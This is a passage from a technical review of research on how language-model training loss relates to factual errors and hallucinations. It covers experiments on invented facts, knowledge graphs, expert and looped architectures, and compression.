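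More direct evidence comes from Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, who asked about the same facts in different formats throughout a run. They used 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, and 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, 100 of them from pretraining. The six formats were:

- completing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
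- choosing the right option
- choosing the wrong option
- judging whether a statement is true

For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues found the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gave the correct answer a high probability across ten wordings. They reasoned that if a model stores a fact once and uses it for every format, then a fact it can retrieve in one format should also be available in another as soon as the model can handle that other format. They counted a model as able to handle a format from the first checkpoint at which it retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

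In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, the fact was still missing in the other format at the expected checkpoint. The share was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Facts that the model could already produce in a sentence, a blank or an open answer carried over to other formats more often than facts it could only recognise among options. Excluding the judging of statements, which the model learned late, the rates were 40% to 90% for facts it could produce and 3% to 42% for facts it could only recognise.

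The number of errors counted at a checkpoint therefore depends on the question format. These facts are mostly well known, so the results may differ for obscure ones.

### The growth of closed-book accuracy

On ordinary closed-book questions, accuracy usually rises steadily during a run. In Du and colleagues' models, TriviaQA accuracy rose smoothly as loss fell. A later paper, *Diversity or Precision?*, also reports steady gains during the mid-training of three versions of a model that uses about 0.5 billion of its 10 billion parameters for each token. One version answered 35.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly after 25 billion tokens of mid-training, 37.2% after 50 billion, 37.8% after 75 billion and 38.4% after 100 billion. The other two also improved from each checkpoint to the next.

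OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints, shows similar growth on a harder task. *How2Everything* (2026) scores the instructions that models write for practical tasks. Writing good instructions takes more than recalling facts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about factual errors. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with token counts calculated from training steps.

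| Training steps | Tokens (trillions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 46,000 | 0.19 | 2.61 |
| 93,000 | 0.39 | 4.74 |
| 187,000 | 0.78 | 7.10 |
| 371,000 | 1.56 | 7.66 |
| 557,000 | 2.34 | 8.39 |
| 743,000 | 3.12 | 8.84 |

The score rises at every checkpoint, but four fifths of the improvement comes in the first quarter of the steps. The 1-billion-parameter version, released in 2025, improved from 0.06 to 1.59 during pretraining, with one small dip. Mid-training then raised its score to 6.39, a much larger gain than in all of pretraining. Checkpoints from before and after a change of data are therefore not directly comparable.

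Some kinds of fact take longer to learn than others. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed the original OLMo 7B through 40 snapshots and checked whether the first token of the correct answer was the most probable one. This accuracy first reached 80% at the 5th snapshot for places, but only at the 14th for people's names. By about the 13th snapshot, the correct name was often among the ten most probable tokens even when it was not the most probable. At that stage, as in the Canberra example, gold-answer loss can fall while greedy decoding still produces a wrong answer.

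Gold-answer loss can even rise as accuracy improves. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, tested checkpoints of eight open models, including OLMo 2 7B, on three forms of TriviaQA. Within each run, accuracy on freely written answers correlated well with accuracy on a multiple-choice version, at 0.87 on average. But the average correlation between free-answer accuracy and the log probability of the correct answer was −0.58, so gold-answer loss tended to rise as accuracy improved. With at most ten checkpoints per model, this negative correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and Hangya and colleagues do not identify its cause. The models may have grown more confident in their wrong answers, which can raise loss even when a model makes fewer errors, as in Veličković and colleagues' yes-or-no questions.

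A model's accuracy can also grow steadily while the set of facts it gets right changes. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of closed-book questions about people, places and other subjects. The model learned and forgot facts throughout training, and it learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly at one checkpoint, then learns the answers to 100 more and forgets 60 as its loss falls. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 34%, but it now gives false answers to 60 questions it used to answer correctly.

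## Experiments on training data whose facts are fully known

When a model trained on ordinary text gives a false answer, developers rarely know the training data well enough to tell why. The data may lack the fact, it may include the fact but the model did not retain it, or it may contain the same falsehood. Some researchers therefore train models on invented facts, or on a complete list of real ones, so that a program can check every answer against the training data. They can then change the number of facts, their wording or how often they are repeated, and see whether loss and errors respond in the same way.

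### Facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on facts from Google's graph, each written as a short string. They tested each model by giving it a subject and a relation and letting it complete the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the graph did not list that object for that subject and relation. The models could not abstain, so the hallucination rate is the share of all answers that were false.

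The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings. Each fact appeared once in the data, so a model saw it once in each pass.

| Share of the graph | Facts (millions) | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5 | 1 to 200 |
| 10% | 65 | 1 to 20 |
| 100% | 558 | 1 or 2 |

On a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer had lower training loss and hallucinated less about those facts. When the set grew but the model size and number of passes stayed the same, training loss and hallucinations both rose.

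The rise with more data is unusual, because more training text normally improves a language model. Hron and colleagues attribute it to a lack of repetition. Knowing the tracks on one album does not help with the tracks on another, so each additional fact takes up more of the model's memory. They suspect that ordinary text has the opposite effect because it repeats facts and contains many patterns that do not need memorising.

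Low error rates required a great deal of computation. Models needed at least 20 passes over the training data to approach the lowest hallucination rate for their size, while developers at the time usually trained for one pass or a few. Even on the smallest dataset, the largest model trained for longest gave false answers about 5% of the time. Reaching that rate required a model about ten times larger than the standard recommendation for minimizing loss with a given amount of computation. A developer who follows that recommendation may therefore train a model too small to retain its facts.

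*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) gives another example of how much repetition small models can need. A model with 35 million parameters recalled 83.8% of the facts about 15,000 invented people after seeing each fact 5,780 times. The number of people was chosen to make memorisation difficult for a model of this size.

### More hallucinations without a higher loss

In one case, loss and errors did not move together. On the smallest dataset, the hallucination rates of the 113-million- and 404-million-parameter models rose at some point as training compute increased, but their training loss did not. Hron and colleagues conclude that training had not become unstable, and they give no other explanation. Each point on their curves comes from a separate training run, so chance differences between runs may have contributed.

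False answers can also become much more common with little change in the loss. Hron and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens, including those of the subject and the relation. About 20 facts fit into 256 tokens, so a typical fact takes up about 13. Suppose one model gives every correct object a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.90. Sampling produces twice as many false answers from the second model, 10% instead of 5%, but its average loss is only 0.004 nats per token higher. If the second model predicted the subjects' names slightly better, that would offset the difference.

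When Hron and colleagues asked models about subjects absent from the training data, every model hallucinated at least half the time, since there is usually no way to infer a birth date or the name of a song. Training for more than about 20 passes over the data tended to make these answers worse, even as it reduced errors on the training facts. Loss on held-out facts might have revealed this, but the published curves show only training loss.

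### Fewer false claims or fewer claims

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, also reduced the best model's hallucination rate on its training facts from about 5% to about 1.5% without changing its loss.

Many questions in the graph, such as who wrote a paper, have several correct answers. Hron and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and measured precision, the share of sampled answers that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers listed in the graph that the model gave at least once. Lower temperatures gave higher precision but lower recall. For example, a model that names the same correct song 16 times for an album with ten tracks has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Hron and colleagues point out that making fewer claims is an easy way to hallucinate less, and that training models to refuse when uncertain could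 make them too cautious.

They also trained detectors to recognise false answers and concluded that the remaining errors of larger models are harder to detect. Their choice of metric weakens this evidence. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random guessing equals the share of answers that are false. The score therefore tends to fall when a model makes fewer errors, even if each error is just as easy to recognise.

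### Memorised biographies and unanswered questions

Hron and colleagues tested facts in the same format that the models had seen in training. Users ask questions in many other forms, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can reproduce a fact in its original sentence but fail to give it when asked a question.

One experiment used 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A six-sentence biography of each person gave these details in the same order. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography begins with her birth date, October 2, 1996, and later names her employer, Meta Platforms. After training on the biographies 540 times, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy.

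Allen-Zhu and Li next trained the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its earlier training had included the biographies of both halves, so it only needed to apply the question format to facts it had already memorised. It answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but much lower for most other details. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Models in which the question training adjusted only a small part of the parameters failed too, which makes it unlikely that the question training had erased the facts.

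Accuracy changed dramatically when the training text presented the same facts in more than one way.

| Text about each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies in random orders | 96.6% |

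To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the combination of details before it, such as the birth date and university, but a question supplies only the name. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, a classifier identified every detail almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

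The models in the top and bottom rows of the table had both memorised their training text, so loss on that text would hardly have distinguished them, though loss on new sentences about the same people might have. A low loss on the gold answer guarantees a correct answer with greedy decoding, but only if the evaluator measures the loss after the question itself, rather than on the same words in the middle of a biography.

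Allen-Zhu and Li also improved the model's answers without rewording every biography. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the beginning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with a single biography per person. Giving varied biographies to only some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about the rest. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to connect details with names.

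### New documents at a perplexity near one

These models were trained only on the biographies. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, ran a similar test on Llama 2, which had already been trained on a wide range of text. They continued its training on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and used another language model to write about five test questions per article. The facts are real and some may have been in Llama 2's original training data, so the experiment gives less control than invented biographies do. To estimate how many questions Llama 2 could already answer, Jiang and colleagues also tested the original model.

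The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Training or test condition | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After training on the articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| After further training on questions about other articles | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| With the question training before the articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Original model with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

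The last row is a better benchmark than 100%, because exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. Even so, when the smaller model was trained on the questions after the articles, it answered fewer than half as many questions from memory as it did when given the article. When it was trained on the questions first, it answered about 63% as many.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of passes and the learning rate for the smaller model. Accuracy rose steadily as the perplexity of the articles approached one, the lowest possible value, so a lower loss on a document brought more correct answers about it. But most answers still failed to match the reference when the perplexity was almost one, which they call the "perplexity curse".

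Once perplexity has reached its minimum, it can no longer distinguish between models. Among the runs that reached the minimum, those with more passes over the documents or higher learning rates usually answered more questions correctly, unless the learning rate was excessive. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more aggressive training makes a model less dependent on misleading patterns in the documents. Weighting the words that appear in answers twice as heavily as other words during training did not help.

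The order of training also mattered. In one comparison, the model was trained three times on each training question and its article before moving on to the test articles. It later answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly if the training questions had come before their articles, and 27.2% if they had come after. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model learns facts better if it has first been trained on how people will ask for them. The same approach raised accuracy on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies from 29.6% to 58.1%.

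As perplexity on the new articles fell, the model also correctly answered fewer questions from Natural Questions, a set published in 2019 that mostly covers older Wikipedia articles. Loss on the new documents doesn't measure knowledge of facts stated elsewhere, so a developer who updates a model would also have to measure loss or accuracy on older facts to detect this decline.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a case in which invented facts were added to a pretrained model while accuracy on control questions stayed close to its starting level. However, some of these questions are easy to pass. When the model has to name the disease that penicillin cures, any answer except the invented disease from the new facts counts as correct. A model that had forgotten what penicillin does could still pass, so these questions only show that the new facts did not spread to unrelated subjects, not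 that the model kept its older knowledge.

### The plateau before a model learns facts

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked the loss on invented facts throughout training. They adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and usually trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 people. The training text stated each person's details in 20 ways and the test used five other wordings, so a low test loss could not come from memorised sentences.

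They measured loss only on the tokens that state a detail, added up the loss for each detail and averaged the totals over the six details. A model that has learned which universities, cities and dates exist, but nothing about any individual, can do no better than give every possible value the same probability. With 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 fields of study, 500 companies and about 74,000 dates, its loss averages about 6.8 nats per detail.

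Zucchet and colleagues observed three stages of learning.

1. The loss quickly fell to the level of a model without individual knowledge. Almost no details were correct.
2. The loss stayed at that level. This plateau lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number.
3. The loss fell again, and accuracy rose as the model learned which details belonged to whom.

An untrained model that gives all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability has a loss of at least 10.4 nats per detail. Lowering the loss from there to 6.8 hardly reduces the number of factual errors, because the model has learned only that a company name should follow "works for", just as the model in the Canberra example learned that the reply should begin with a city.

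The plateau also shows that a model can make progress while its loss stays the same. A model's attention patterns determine how strongly it uses each earlier token, and Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with patterns taken from a copy that was further along. Patterns from late in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. During the plateau, the model was apparently learning to attend to the person's name, which it needed to do before it could store facts about that person efficiently.

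In one experiment, a model learned frequent facts first. Of the 128,000 people in its training data, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. After 16,000 training steps, the model gave the celebrities' details correctly but was right only about half the time for everyone else. The celebrities make up 6% of the people but 35% of the biographies. If we count them as fully correct, accuracy is about 67% averaged over the text and 53% averaged over people. Loss on text with the same mixture also gives more weight to the celebrities, so it would underestimate how often the model is wrong about a person chosen at random.

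### Confident answers about unknown people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Soon after the plateau, when the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also started to give high probabilities to wrong details about the unseen people. Its loss on them rose above 6.8 nats, the loss of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

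The model would have been wrong almost every time anyway, so the rise in loss doesn't mean that it gave more false answers. Suppose it must name a stranger's employer and there are 500 companies. If it gives each company the same probability, its loss is 6.2 nats and it is right once in 500 attempts. If it gives one arbitrary company a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among the others, its loss is about 6.9 nats and it is still right about once in 500 attempts. The difference matters when a model may abstain, because a rule that withholds answers with a probability below 0.4 would block every answer in the first case but allow the arbitrary one, which is almost always false, in the second.

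The model was less confident about unknown people than about those it had learned, so a suitable confidence threshold could still catch some of these errors. Zucchet and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this gap would narrow if the same model had to store more people, because their names would become harder to tell apart internally.

Training on new people also damaged the model's knowledge of the original ones. Loss on the original people rose sharply within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, and the damage was greater when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial damage. Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause this damage. Attention patterns remained stable, and a small network without attention reproduced the effect,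 so the damage probably occurred in the layers that store the facts.

The increase in loss was out of proportion to how much the model had forgotten. Even when the loss was almost as high as that of a model with no knowledge of individual people, the model still answered some questions about the original people correctly. A few confident mistakes can raise the average loss so much that it no longer reflects the facts the model still knows.

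### Once-seen facts and deliberate miscalibration

Kalai and Vempala's theorem says that a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts cannot be much lower than the share of facts seen only once in training. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relation on 20,000 real films. They described each film by an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They drew 5,000 descriptions as training data, varying how unevenly the films were repeated. The trained model wrote 5,000 descriptions of its own, and the researchers counted any that did not match one of the 20,000 films as a hallucination.

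The hallucination rate rose with the share of once-seen facts, as the theorem suggests. However, the experiment used a bigram model, which predicts each item from only the one before it. After "Science Fiction", it cannot use the film's title and can only pick a year in which some science fiction film came out. It would make this kind of error even if every film appeared a hundred times. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but followed the same general relation.

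Under the theorem, an uncalibrated model can also make fewer errors. To make one, Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to some of the training examples. In the bigram model, counting 312 of the 5,000 examples one extra time cut hallucinations by half in some cases. The share of once-seen facts in the original data stayed the same.

They repeated the experiment with small pretrained language models that they trained further on invented biographies. They trained T5-small normally at first, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucinations in freely written biographies fell by about 40%. When the model had to complete a sentence about a particular person, its error rate dipped and then returned to roughly its earlier level. With ordinary training throughout, the error rate on sentence completions continued to fall slowly, but the freely written biographies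 contained more falsehoods.

The extra weight therefore did not help the model recall more facts when asked. Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to a shift in probability towards statements the model is confident about, so it writes uncertain ones less often. They warn that such a model may keep returning to the repeated facts. The shift resembles the effect of lowering the temperature in Hron and colleagues' experiment.

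The intervention probably increased the loss. Miscalibration and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source both rose afterwards and stayed high. For complete statements, this divergence is the excess loss, so a rise implies that the model predicts text from the source less well. Miao and Kearns calculated the divergence for groups of statements with similar probabilities and did not publish the loss itself, so the size of the increase is unknown. Their result still suggests that a model with a higher loss can write fewer falsehoods.

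The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. T5 uses one network to read its input and another to write its output, while GPT-2, like most current language models, uses a single network for both. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repeating examples increased hallucinations when done at the end and reduced them by 8–10% when done at the beginning. The 40% reduction for T5-small is therefore a poor guide to what developers could expect from the same method today.

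Giving true statements extra weight can also backfire. Guo and Li trained small networks to accept facts and reject falsehoods, and varied how much each group counted towards the loss. When facts counted for more, the networks became more confident about them but also accepted many more falsehoods. Guo and Li recommend emphasizing the rejection of false statements. Miao and Kearns's models were not trained on statements labelled as false, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

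### Where invented facts differ from ordinary text

On the knowledge graph, lower loss goes with fewer errors partly because nearly every token there belongs to the name of something or to a relation between two things, so a model can hardly lower its loss much without learning facts. In an ordinary article, much of the loss comes from word choice, which a model can learn to predict better without learning more facts. These experiments therefore do not show how strongly loss and errors are related for web text.

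Invented facts are also harder to guess than real ones. Zucchet and colleagues drew each person's university, employer and home city independently, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Real facts are often related, and a larger model might use these relations to answer questions about people it has never read about. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that abilities which appear only in larger models could reduce hallucinations on unseen facts. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, and the biography models trained from scratch were smaller.

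The training data in these experiments contain no popular misconceptions for a model to imitate, so the results do not bear on the errors that TruthfulQA measures. Most of the tests also require an answer to every question, so they can show whether a model has retained a fact and how confident it is, but not how often it would answer "I don't know" if allowed.

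## Architectures that reach the same loss with different amounts of factual knowledge

Du and colleagues' models were about equally accurate on trivia questions when they had equal loss, but they all shared one architecture. In some other architectures, the number of parameters is less closely tied to the amount of computation per token. These models can reach a given loss with many more parameters than an ordinary transformer, or with fewer. If the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, models with equal loss might recall different numbers of facts.

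### More or fewer parameters for the same computation

Each transformer layer has an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. The model's active parameters are the ones that process a given token, while its total parameters also include the idle experts. Sparsity is the share of experts that are idle, so a model that uses 2 of 64 experts has a sparsity of about 97%.

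A looped model sends the text through the same block of layers several times. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 24 different layers, but with half as many parameters in the layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 looped and ordinary models on web text to measure what the repetition contributes. Their formula is

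effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × looped parameters

where r is the number of passes through the looped block. The result is the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same number of training tokens. With four passes, each looped parameter counts as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, ordinary ones. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matches the loss of an ordinary model with 580 million, though it costs as much to train as one with a billion.

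Looping does not seem to increase a model's capacity to store facts. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of about two bits of knowledge per parameter after sufficient training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports about the same figure for small models that ran their layers once and for models that ran them four times. Identifying one of 500 companies takes about 9 bits, so storing a person's employer would take four or five parameters. At two bits per parameter, the looped model with 410 million parameters could store 0.82 billion bits and the ordinary one with 580 million could store 1.16 billion, although their losses are equal.

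As in the Canberra example, two models can have the same average loss even if one is much worse at predicting the tokens that state facts, as long as it is better at predicting other tokens.

Researchers can test whether loss alone determines factual recall by plotting recall accuracy against loss for each architecture. If it does, all architectures should lie on the same curve. If mixture-of-experts models lie above dense ones, they recall more facts at the same loss.

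### Expert models compared with dense ones

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) began *Mixture of Parrots* with a test of pure memorisation. They trained small models on phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries, each a random five-letter name and an eight-digit number. They then gave the models names from the phone book and counted an answer as correct only if all eight digits were right. They recorded the largest phone book for which a model reached 90% accuracy.

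A mixture-of-experts model could memorise as large a phone book as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even when only 2 of its 64 experts were active. One with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. But adding experts helped little when models had to find the shortest path between two points in a new network of 50 points. On that task, active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did.

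A counting argument explains why memorisation depends on the total number of parameters. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes or no to n items. A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it needs at least n/c parameters to be able to store any assignment. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that an expert model can divide the items among its experts and use only a small part of its parameters to look up any one item.

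The phone-book experiment compares models of equal size, not equal loss. A comparison at equal loss would hardly have shown a difference in recall, because a model can lower its loss on a phone book very little without memorising entries. The same is true of the facts in Hron and colleagues' knowledge graph.

For their comparison at equal loss, Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and expert models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 63 billion tokens of educational web pages, machine-written textbooks and Wikipedia. They measured perplexity on 5,000 held-out sequences from the same mixture, and world knowledge as the average score on five sets of closed-book questions, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They also tested the models on nine common-sense tasks, and trained separate models on mathematical text for five tests of mathematics.

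| Models compared at equal | World knowledge | Common sense and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About the same | Dense models better |
| Validation perplexity | Expert models better | About the same |

In the bottom row, which is the direct test, loss did not fully determine recall. An expert model may need many more total parameters than a dense one to reach the same perplexity, so the result fits the idea that extra parameters store extra facts. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that different designs tend to lower the loss in different ways, and that expert models tend to do it by memorising.

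The training mixture complicates this interpretation. It included three copies of the training sets of all the question-answering and common-sense tests, about a billion tokens in total. Jelassi and colleagues added them so that the models would know the question format, which Allen-Zhu and Li had found matters a great deal for recall. But if some test questions resemble training questions, a model that memorises better could score higher without knowing more about the world. Expert models in the mathematical collection did show a larger gap than dense models between their accuracy on training problems and on new ones. However, expert models had no advantage at equal perplexity on the common-sense tests, even though the mixture included those training sets too.

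### Changing the share of idle experts

Two later studies found that loss predicted test results regardless of sparsity, except on certain kinds of task. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with sparsity from 0% (dense) to 98% on RedPajama, a collection of web pages, code and Wikipedia articles. Models with equal training loss had about equal error rates at every level of sparsity on tests of common sense, language understanding and what the researchers call world knowledge.

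Reading comprehension was the exception. Denser models did better at the same loss when the answer was in a passage the model had just read. Abnar and colleagues suggest that these questions require more computation per token than sparser models provide, but they call for further analysis.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested factual recall more directly. Their models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens of web text, academic papers, books and mathematics, and plotted error rates against training loss, including results from intermediate checkpoints.

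On TriviaQA, the error rate fell with the loss, and sparsity made little difference. The loss on the correct answers also fell steadily. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, among models with equal training loss, those with more active experts did better. When Nakamura and colleagues added idle experts and kept the number of active ones the same, training loss continued to fall, but accuracy on GSM8K eventually got worse.

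The models had trained on many problems similar to those in GSM8K, so Nakamura and colleagues repeated the experiment without the main sources of such problems. The pattern on GSM8K remained, even when they had each model attempt every problem 128 times and took the most frequent answer. They suggest that when the amount of training text is fixed, adding experts leaves each one with fewer training examples, which harms reasoning more than memory.

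Training settings had a similar effect. Among models with the same training loss, those trained with lower learning rates and smaller starting values for their parameters did better at mathematics. TriviaQA results at a given loss hardly depended on these settings.

### Looped models compared with ordinary ones

Looped models reach a given loss with fewer parameters, so they allow a test in the other direction. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary and looped models trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text. The baseline for most comparisons was an ordinary model with 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters. The paper averages accuracy over four closed-book question sets, five sets of questions about a supplied passage, and four simple reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable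 assignments.

Their results include two pairs of models with almost equal perplexity.

| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Questions about a passage | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 35.7% |
| 8 layers, run three times | 8.19 | 8.5% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| 8 layers, run once | 8.75 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 33.0% |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 56.9% |

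In each pair, the two models have nearly the same closed-book accuracy, but the looped model is about 4 points better when the question comes with a passage and at least 19 points better at simple reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted checkpoints from each run. The lines for looped and ordinary models nearly coincided for closed-book questions but differed for the other tasks.

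The match on closed-book questions is less close in relative terms because all the scores are low, with every model in the table getting more than nine out of ten questions wrong. An advantage of 0.4 points over a score of 6.3% is a relative advantage of about 6%, compared with about 15% when the models are given a passage.

One looped model departs further from the line. Its first four and last four layers run once, and the four in the middle run four times, so it has as many parameters as an ordinary 12-layer model. It has a perplexity of 7.81 and a closed-book accuracy of 11.0%, while a straight line between the ordinary 12-layer and 24-layer models gives an expected accuracy of 9.5% at the same loss. Saunshi and colleagues also found different recall at nearly the same loss when they trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made its blocks of layers resemble one another, as if it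 were looped. Its perplexity was 7.38, compared with 7.40 without the penalty, but its closed-book accuracy was 12.5% instead of 11.2%.

None of these looped models recalled fewer facts than an ordinary model with the same loss, which suggests that storage capacity was not the limit. A likely reason is that the capacity of two bits per parameter applies to models that have seen each fact many times. Most facts in ordinary text appear less often, so a model may fail to learn them even when it has plenty of capacity left.

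### Why the results differ

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from how the studies classify tests.

| Test | Jelassi and colleagues | Abnar and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | World knowledge | Not included | Memorisation |
| ARC (science questions) | Common sense | World knowledge | Not included |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Common sense | Language understanding | Memorisation |

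Abnar and colleagues tested world knowledge with the two ARC sets and TruthfulQA, none of which measures closed-book recall as TriviaQA does. Jelassi and colleagues, who count ARC as common sense, also found little difference between designs on such tests at equal perplexity, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The disagreement is with Nakamura and colleagues, who did test TriviaQA.

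The two studies' results may differ because Jelassi and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, while Nakamura and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models and so could not have found a lasting difference between the two types. A small gap is also harder to see on a plot that includes early checkpoints, because accuracy varies so much along the curve. The range of total parameters is a less likely explanation, since it is wide in both studies.

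The training data also differ. Jelassi and colleagues trained their models on three passes through Wikipedia, which made up about 19% of their mixture. It made up about 3% of Nakamura and colleagues' mixture. A design that memorises well has more to gain from repeated, fact-rich text. Nakamura and colleagues do not list TriviaQA's training set as a source, but their mixture includes Flan, a large collection of example tasks that may contain similar questions.

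The choice of loss may also matter, because Jelassi and colleagues used loss on held-out text and Nakamura and colleagues used training loss. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that expert models overfit more to repeated data, so they improve more on the training text than on new text. Suppose a dense model and an expert model both have a held-out loss of 2.50, but the dense model's training loss is 2.48 and the expert model's is 2.45. If the expert model recalls more facts, it lies above the dense model on a plot of factual accuracy against held-out loss. On a plot against training loss, both models could lie on one curve, because the expert model has both higher accuracy and lower loss. Nobody has tested whether using training loss would remove the gap that Jelassi and colleagues found.

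Adding parameters does not always increase a model's factual knowledge. *MoRE* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models trained on a data mixture based on one from Jelassi and colleagues. Versions with five to six times as many total parameters, but the same computation per token, did as well as or better than the originals on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model with a built-in lookup table scored 3 points higher than a mixture-of-experts model on MMLU's exam questions and 5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Neither comparison holds loss equal, but the second shows that additional memory can help with reasoning as well as knowledge.

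Nakamura et al. and Saunshi et al. both found that factual recall follows loss more closely than reasoning does. Abnar et al.'s results fit this, because their one exception involves using a passage rather than remembering facts. Jelassi et al. found the opposite for expert and dense models, which were about equal at reasoning when their perplexity was equal, but not at recall. When the design changes, loss is therefore usually a better guide to factual recall than to reasoning, but a dense and an expert model with the same loss may still answer different numbers of questions wrongly. In the one study that compared them on closed-book questions at equal loss, the expert models made fewer errors.

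## Compressed models: small rises in perplexity, larger losses of facts

Developers often compress a finished model so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Compression is also a convenient way to test how loss relates to factual errors, because the compressed copy has the same training data, tokenizer and design as the original. Researchers can compress a model slightly, measure its perplexity on the same text again, and check which questions it now gets wrong.

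Pruning sets some of a model's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) to zero. Sparsity here means the share of weights that are zero, not the share of idle experts. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. A common method divides a group of numbers by a step, chosen so that the largest number fits, and rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest number is 7, the step is 1, and 2.3 becomes 2. If the group also contains a 70, the step is 10, and every number between −5 and 5 becomes zero. Developers can quantise only the weights or also the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text.

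### An early warning from pruned chatbots

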